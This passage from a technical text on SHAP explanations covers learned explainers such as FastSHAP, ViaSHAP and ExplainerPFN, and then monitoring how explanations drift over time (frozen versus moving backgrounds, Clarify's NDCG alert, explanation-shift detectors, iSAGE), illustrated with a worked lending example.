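The obvious way to train such a network would be to show it many inputs with their correct SHAP values, but calculating those is the very expense that FastSHAP is meant to avoid. It uses Kernel SHAP's regression instead. Kernel SHAP solves a separate regression for each input, whereas FastSHAP adjusts one set of network parameters, $\theta$, to minimise the same error over all inputs:

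$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Each training step samples an input $x$ and a coalition $S$, with $S$ drawn in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights. The network outputs a share for every feature. The program adds up the shares of the features in $S$, compares the sum with the coalition's value minus the base value, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference.

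In the example of the refused applicant and the four past applicants, debt alone adds 0.5 to the base value and the missed payment alone adds 1.5. The two shares can't match both of these values, because they have to add up to 2.5. Splitting the remaining 0.5 equally gives the smallest total error, with shares of 0.75 and 1.75, which are the exact SHAP values. The network isn't given these values during training, but reducing the error moves its outputs towards them.

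The shares do not add up to the right total by themselves. FastSHAP enforces local accuracy by dividing the gap equally among the $M$ features:

$$\phi_i^{\text{new}}=\phi_i+\frac{1}{M}\Big[v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j\Big].$$

If the network outputs 0.6 for debt and 1.5 for the missed payment, the total is 0.4 too low, so the correction adds 0.2 to each share, giving 0.8 and 1.7. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never increases the total squared error, but it can make a single share less accurate. If the network had output 0.35 and 1.75, the correction would change them to 0.55 and 1.95, and the missed payment's share would go from exactly right to 0.2 too high. As with Kernel SHAP, a correct sum is therefore no evidence that the shares are correct.

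Applying the correction during training as well makes the network more accurate. On census data, the average distance from the true SHAP values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 with it applied only to the finished network's outputs, and 0.023 with it also applied during training.

By default, FastSHAP uses a conditional value function, which it estimates with another network trained to reproduce the model's output when some features are hidden. The corrected shares add up to that network's output for the complete input, which can differ slightly from the model's prediction. An auditor who compares them with marginal SHAP values will also find differences unrelated to FastSHAP's accuracy. FastSHAP can also use marginal and baseline value functions, and it did about equally well with them on a bank's marketing data.

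Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP's accuracy on tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, using Kernel SHAP run to convergence as the reference. On three of the four datasets, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy from a single run, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Sampling methods can keep improving an estimate by evaluating more coalitions, but rerunning FastSHAP's trained network produces the same estimate.

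The speed gains were largest for images. In a 2021 test on a single graphics processor, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in 0.04 minutes, while Kernel SHAP took about 454 minutes. But FastSHAP first needed about 694 minutes of training, so it saved time overall only after about 1,530 images. Jethani and colleagues had switched the correction off for images, so the network in this test did not enforce local accuracy.

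"FastSHAP: Real-Time Shapley Value Estimation" reports tests of whether image explanations picked out the pixels that mattered, because true SHAP values could not be calculated for the images. When the most important regions were removed first, the classifier's average accuracy fell to 0.42 with FastSHAP's ranking and 0.54 with Kernel SHAP's, where lower is better and both methods used the same value function. When the most important regions were added first to an empty image, Kernel SHAP did better, with 0.86 against FastSHAP's 0.78. These tests measure how useful a ranking is for finding informative pixels, not how close the explanations are to the true SHAP values.

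### Later learned explainers

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found a simpler way to train an explainer. They calculate a rough, cheap estimate $\tilde\phi(x)$ for each training input and fit an ordinary regression to the estimates. If the estimates are right on average, the expected training error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\phi(x;\theta)-\tilde\phi(x)\|^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\phi(x;\theta)-\phi(x)\|^2\big]+\text{noise}.$$

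The noise does not depend on $\theta$, so minimising the error against rough estimates also minimises the error against the true values. Noise therefore only slows training, but if the estimates are biased, the network learns the wrong function no matter how many it trains on. For example, a lender that computed its training estimates with k-means background data would build the k-means error into every live explanation.

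In experiments on photographs divided into 196 patches, the trained network was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the estimates it was trained on used about a tenth as many samples. Training on estimates from a method with a known bias gave poor results, as the theory predicts. With equal computing time, the approach was about as accurate as FastSHAP. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) extended learned explainers to neural operators, networks whose inputs are whole functions instead of rows of numbers.

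An explainer that is accurate on average can still explain some inputs badly. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) show a restaurant review for which the slow reference method identified the words "not amazing" as a reason for the negative rating, but a learned explainer missed them. They try to detect such cases either by training 20 explainers with different seeds and measuring how much they disagree about an input, or by training a further model to predict the explainer's error.

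On census data, the mean squared error was below 0.003 for the half of the inputs that seemed most reliable, compared with 0.014 for all inputs. On data about news articles, the error fell only from 0.032 to 0.025. For the doubtful inputs, the method runs a short sampling calculation and takes a weighted average of the sampled and learned explanations. This average was better than the sampled explanation alone, even on datasets where sampling was less accurate than the learned explainer. A lender using this method would have to allow for longer delays on the doubtful inputs.

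Another approach needs no separate explainer. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) train one network, ViaSHAP, to output a share for each feature and use the sum of the shares as its prediction. Local accuracy then holds by construction, and the explanation adds no delay. The training error combines the prediction error with FastSHAP's error for the shares, because otherwise the network could divide a correct prediction among the features in any way.

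On 25 datasets, the best version of ViaSHAP predicted about as well as XGBoost and random forests, with no statistically significant difference, and its shares were closer to the true SHAP values than FastSHAP's. Versions built from ordinary neural networks predicted less well. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained ViaSHAP outputs exact Shapley values, but their proof uses the uniqueness theorem without the symmetry axiom, so it has the same gap as Lundberg and Lee's. In practice the shares are approximate anyway. A lender would also have to replace its scoring model to use the method.

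In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) try to predict SHAP values without access to the model. They train a network on artificial datasets, then give it only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. Models that make the same predictions for those inputs can have different SHAP values, so the network estimates what is typical for such data, not the values for one particular model. For random forests on 11 datasets, the correlation between the network's estimates and the true SHAP values ranged from 0.098 to 0.897.

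This may help an outside investigator who has no other evidence, but it is a poor basis for telling an applicant why a particular model refused a loan. TabPFN did better on seven of the 11 datasets when given just ten real SHAP explanations, and Tolay's XGBoost model produced that many in less than 10 milliseconds.

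## Explanations when data and models change

Many live systems use a fixed model, whose parameters change only when someone releases a new version. In online learning, the system updates the model as data arrive, after every observation or small batch. "Online" has a different meaning in "online explanation". A system can explain a fixed model's predictions online, and an auditor can explain a saved copy of a constantly learning model offline.

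Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, note that an explanation given to a credit applicant may lose its validity after a single update of the model. They distinguish two kinds of concept drift, or change in the data. In real drift, the relation between the features and the outcome changes, as when a recession makes people with high debt default more often. In virtual drift, the mix of applicants changes but people with the same features behave as before. A fixed model stays the same in both cases. A model that keeps learning should change under real drift, and it may also change under virtual drift because it learns from a different mix of cases.

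Haug and colleagues trained a logistic regression on artificial data and found that both kinds of drift drastically changed its average SHAP values. They also found large changes in SHAP values on real data from 315 people who took an IQ test in four blocks of tasks. The task number had a stronger negative SHAP value in the later blocks, which were harder.

### Separating the causes of a change

Even with the same value function and an exact calculation, two explanations for the same person can differ because the input row, the background data or the model has changed. An analyst can separate these causes by starting from the old explanation and replacing one of the three at a time.

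Suppose someone applies to the lender in January and again in June. In January the model is $3a+2b$, where $a$ is the number of missed payments and $b$ is the number of loans. The applicant has two missed payments and three loans, and the background averages are zero missed payments and one loan. By June, one missed payment has dropped off the applicant's credit file, the background average for missed payments has risen to one, and the lender has updated the model to $4a+2b$.

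| Step | Base value | Missed payments | Loans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January explanation | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Replace the row with (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Then replace the background, now averaging (1, 1) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Then replace the model with $4a+2b$ | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The share for missed payments falls by 6, and in this order the new row and the new background account for 3 each. The new model seems to make no difference, because by then the applicant has exactly the average number of missed payments. But if the analyst replaces the model first, the share rises from 6 to 8.

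Dividing credit among these three changes is the original credit problem with the changes as players. The analyst can compute the result for all eight combinations of old and new model, row and background, then average each change's effect over the six possible orders. This assigns +1 to the model update and −3.5 each to the row and the background. The analyst can also use a single fixed order, provided it is stated and used every time. With either method, only the change of row reflects something that happened to the applicant.

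The procedure needs the old model and the old background data, so a lender that uses online learning has to save copies of the model as it learns. The lender should also measure the sampling error first. Retraining can change SHAP values even when the data stay the same.

### Frozen and moving backgrounds

The lender can keep the background rows fixed or update them over time, for example by always using the applicants from the last 90 days.

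If the background is frozen, a share of 6 for missed payments is measured against the same reference in June as in January. A moving background changes with the customers, so an applicant's share can change even when the row and the model stay the same.

A moving background can also hide the change that a monitoring team wants to find. Suppose a downturn adds one missed payment to every application, and the model remains $3a+2b$. The average share for missed payments rises by 3 against the frozen background but stays at zero against a background of current applicants, because in a linear model the shares always average zero over the background rows. With the current background, the downturn appears only in the base value, which rises by 3.

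A frozen background also causes problems as it becomes outdated. After several years of inflation, nearly every applicant earns more than the average in the old rows, so income will seem to count in nearly everyone's favour. The marginal calculation will also combine old incomes with new debts in ways that may no longer occur. Haug and colleagues mention a static sample of training data as one possible reference, but note that it may need updating when the data change.

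A frozen background is the better default for monitoring, because monitoring compares one month with another. The lender can replace the background on planned dates and, for a few weeks, explain the same applicants against both the old and new backgrounds. A moving background suits questions about the present, such as why this applicant scored higher than other recent applicants, as long as nobody compares the answers across months.

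### A drift alert based on rankings

The monitoring service in Amazon SageMaker Clarify compares global SHAP values from the training data with those from live data. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, it does so with a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Let $a(f)$ be the attribution of feature $f$ in the training data, $f_i$ the feature in place $i$ of the training ranking, and $f'_i$ the feature in place $i$ of the live ranking. Then

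$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

The logarithm gives lower places less weight. If the two rankings match, the score is 1. AWS illustrates the score with a hypothetical college admissions model.

| Feature | Attribution in training data | Attribution in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
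| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The live data reverse the ranking. The first three places have divisors of 1, 1.585 and 2, so the numerator is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715. The denominator is 0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040, so the score is 0.715/1.040 = 0.69. Clarify raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

With this threshold, some important changes trigger no alert. If only the SAT score and the grade average swapped places, the score would be 0.93, so the college would get no alert even though the leading feature had changed. In a model with two features, reversing their order triggers an alert only if the second had less than about 62% of the first's attribution in training.

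The formula also uses the live attributions only to rank the features. Suppose they were 0.72 for the SAT score, 0.71 for the grade average and 0.70 for class rank. The attribution for class rank would have grown fourteenfold, but the score would still be a perfect 1. The score also can't show a change of direction if the global values are averages of absolute SHAP values, as in AWS's own example code. A feature that used to raise the model's output for most people could start to lower it without changing the ranking.

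When an alert does occur, it doesn't identify the feature responsible. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* shows that the log contains one combined score for each model output and no field for features. But the monitoring jobs also publish every feature's global SHAP value and the expected value, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*. A team that plots these numbers would notice class rank's growing importance at once.

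Like the rest of Clarify, the monitoring service has been closed to new customers since 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends running the SHAP library on a schedule instead and tracking attribution drift as one more metric in a general monitoring pipeline. But none of the seven solutions listed in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* has attribution drift as its stated focus, so a lender will probably have to write the code for that itself. It will also have to choose an alert threshold. One of the listed solutions raises an alert for input data drift when more than 30% of the features drift, and another does so when more than 5% drift, which suggests that such defaults are conventions.

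### Comparing distributions of explanations

A ranking compresses thousands of explanations into a short list. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the explanations themselves. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute SHAP values for held-out cases from the same source as the training data, and label these explanations "old".
2. Compute SHAP values for new cases with the same model, and label them "new".
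3. Train a second model, here a logistic regression, to tell old explanations from new ones.
4. Test it on explanations that it has not seen.

The test result is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the second model gives a randomly chosen new explanation a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC near 0.5 means the model cannot distinguish new explanations from old ones. If it can, its coefficients indicate which features' SHAP values have shifted.

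In artificial tests with 50,000 cases, Mougan and colleagues compared the SHAP values with simpler signals.

| Change in the new data | Visible in single inputs? | Visible in predictions? | Visible in SHAP values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs that the model multiplies become slightly correlated | No | Yes | Yes |
| An input that the outcome does not depend on rises by 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Two inputs that the model adds swap their ranges | Yes | No | Yes |

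The second test shows how SHAP values can prevent a false alarm about an irrelevant feature. The third is the best argument for using SHAP values in addition to predictions. Its model is $x_1+x_2$. In the old data, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both datasets, but the average SHAP value of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 and that of $x_2$ falls from 0 to −1.

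This depends on keeping the background frozen. If the analyst also moved the background to the new data, both averages would return to zero and the two sets of explanations would have identical distributions. Mougan and colleagues avoided the problem by using path-dependent TreeSHAP for their tree models, because its weights come from the training rows.

They also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes, and applied it to 2018 data. The detected shift was smallest in California, where only the year differed, and largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

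An AUC of 0.5 does not prove that the distribution of explanations is unchanged. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same kind of test to compare a model's treatment of social groups, proves that if two distributions match, every classifier has an AUC of 0.5. But a particular classifier can also have an AUC of 0.5 when the distributions differ. Suppose a model has one feature, whose shares were −1 and +1 in equal numbers and are now −3 and +3. A logistic regression can only rank explanations in increasing or decreasing order of the share, so its AUC is 0.5 even though every share has tripled in size. A more flexible classifier, such as a decision tree, would find the difference.

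Mougan and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the detector cannot detect real drift, because the SHAP values of a fixed model depend on inputs and not on outcomes. If a recession doubled the default rate among people with the same features, the explanations would stay the same while the predictions became badly wrong. For the same reason, the size of a shift doesn't indicate how much accuracy the model has lost. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) presents the method as a check to run before predictions reach users, when the outcomes are still unknown. This is valuable in lending, where a default may come years after the decision.

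Once outcomes are known, SHAP can divide the model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features. Lundberg and colleagues did this with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The plot for room 6 showed when the swap began, because from then on the feature increased the error instead of reducing it. The plots also revealed that the data already contained a temporary configuration fault from the hospital.

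### Importance that updates with the model

*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) introduced an incremental version of SAGE for models that keep learning. SAGE uses the Shapley value to divide a model's overall accuracy among its features. The total is the reduction in average error from using all the features instead of always predicting the mean. iSAGE therefore estimates each feature's overall importance and does not explain individual predictions.

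Each new observation brings one small update. Suppose an average applicant has a predicted default probability of 0.2, and a borrower who has high debt and missed a payment then defaults. The program adds the two features in a random order, say debt first. Adding the debt raises the prediction to 0.5, and adding the missed payment raises it to 0.9. The squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.25 to 0.01, so debt gets 0.39 and the missed payment gets 0.24. If the borrower had repaid, the error would have risen at each step, and both numbers would be negative.

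The program then mixes each result, $\Delta_t(i)$, into the running estimate:

$$\hat\phi_t(i)=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}(i)+\alpha\,\Delta_t(i).$$

Old results lose weight at a rate set by $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$, a result loses half its weight after about 693 further observations. A larger $\alpha$ discounts old results faster but makes the estimate noisier.

One version of iSAGE takes values for absent features from a small store of past rows. Every new row replaces a randomly chosen one, so recent rows are the most common. With 100 rows in the store, a row has an even chance of surviving 69 replacements. The background data therefore changes over time, which makes sense because the model is changing too. A second version estimates the conditional value function with decision trees that also learn continuously.

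Muschalik and colleagues tested the method on artificial streams they built to switch abruptly between tasks, each with a fixed model and known SAGE values. They compared the method with recomputing SAGE over a sliding window of the latest observations. The table gives the mean squared errors for windows of 1,000 observations.

| Frequency of change | iSAGE | Window, same number of model runs | Window, 20 times as many runs |
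|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.038 | 0.462 | 0.420 |
| Middle | 0.027 | 0.399 | 0.320 |
| Low | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Just after a switch, most of the window still holds cases from the old task, which the new model predicts badly, so more computation hardly helps. But the window sometimes reaches the correct values sooner than iSAGE, since it eventually drops old cases completely while iSAGE only reduces their weight. On fixed datasets, iSAGE agreed with ordinary SAGE on average but varied more.

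Real streams have no known correct values, so the other results are demonstrations. In electricity market data, one price feature had no values for roughly the first 20,000 observations. iSAGE showed when the model began to rely on that feature, which a plot of accuracy alone would not have shown. In a simulated water network, iSAGE made a faulty pressure sensor easy to identify.

### Single predictions from a learning model

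Haug and colleagues propose CDLEEDS, a method that detects when a model update may have made the stored explanation of a single prediction outdated, so that the system can recompute only the affected explanations. By local accuracy, the SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the base value. If this difference has changed, at least one SHAP value has changed too, and checking the difference requires no SHAP calculation. To avoid scoring every customer again after each update, CDLEEDS groups similar recent observations and looks for changes in each group. In experiments, it greatly reduced the number of recalculations.

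However, the check can miss a change because it uses only the total. Suppose an update changes the model from $3a+2b$ to $2a+3b-1$, where $a$ is the number of missed payments and $b$ is the number of loans. For an applicant with two missed payments and three loans, and background averages of 0 and 1, the score stays at 12 and the base value at 2. But the share for missed payments falls from 6 to 4 and the share for loans rises from 4 to 6, so the main reason for the score changes without the check detecting it. An old explanation is outdated only for questions about the current model. A January explanation is still the right one for a January refusal, even if the model has changed since.

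*Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) presents DAFI, a method that also tries to limit how often a system computes SHAP values. DAFI compares the feature distributions in the two latest training batches. If they differ enough, it computes SHAP values for the cases being explained. Otherwise, it uses a measure based on the splits along each case's path through the trees, which takes much less computation. It keeps no running average, so the only earlier data it has to discard is the previous batch. It also drops the signs of the SHAP values, so its results show how much a feature mattered for a case but not in which direction.

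They tested DAFI on a continuously learning random forest that separated attacks from harmless traffic in a mobile network.

| Method | Time | Same top features as SHAP | Same top features in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP every time | 1,488 s | 100% | 100% |
| Cheap measure every time | 9 s | 27% | 9% |
| DAFI | 674 s | 55% | 40% |

Belkhiter and colleagues see this as a good balance, but DAFI agrees with SHAP automatically whenever it uses SHAP. A program that used SHAP for a random 45% of batches would take about as long as DAFI. If all batches took equally long, it should match the top features about 60% of the time and their order about 50% of the time, both more often than DAFI does. The comparison is rough, because SHAP slows down as the stream gains features. Still, the results don't show that detecting drift is a good way to decide when to compute SHAP values.

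DeltaSHAP, a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues, explains the change in a prediction over time instead of the prediction itself. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) gives patient monitoring as an example. A doctor whose patient's risk score has just risen from 20% to 60% may care more about what caused the rise than about how the patient differs from an average one.
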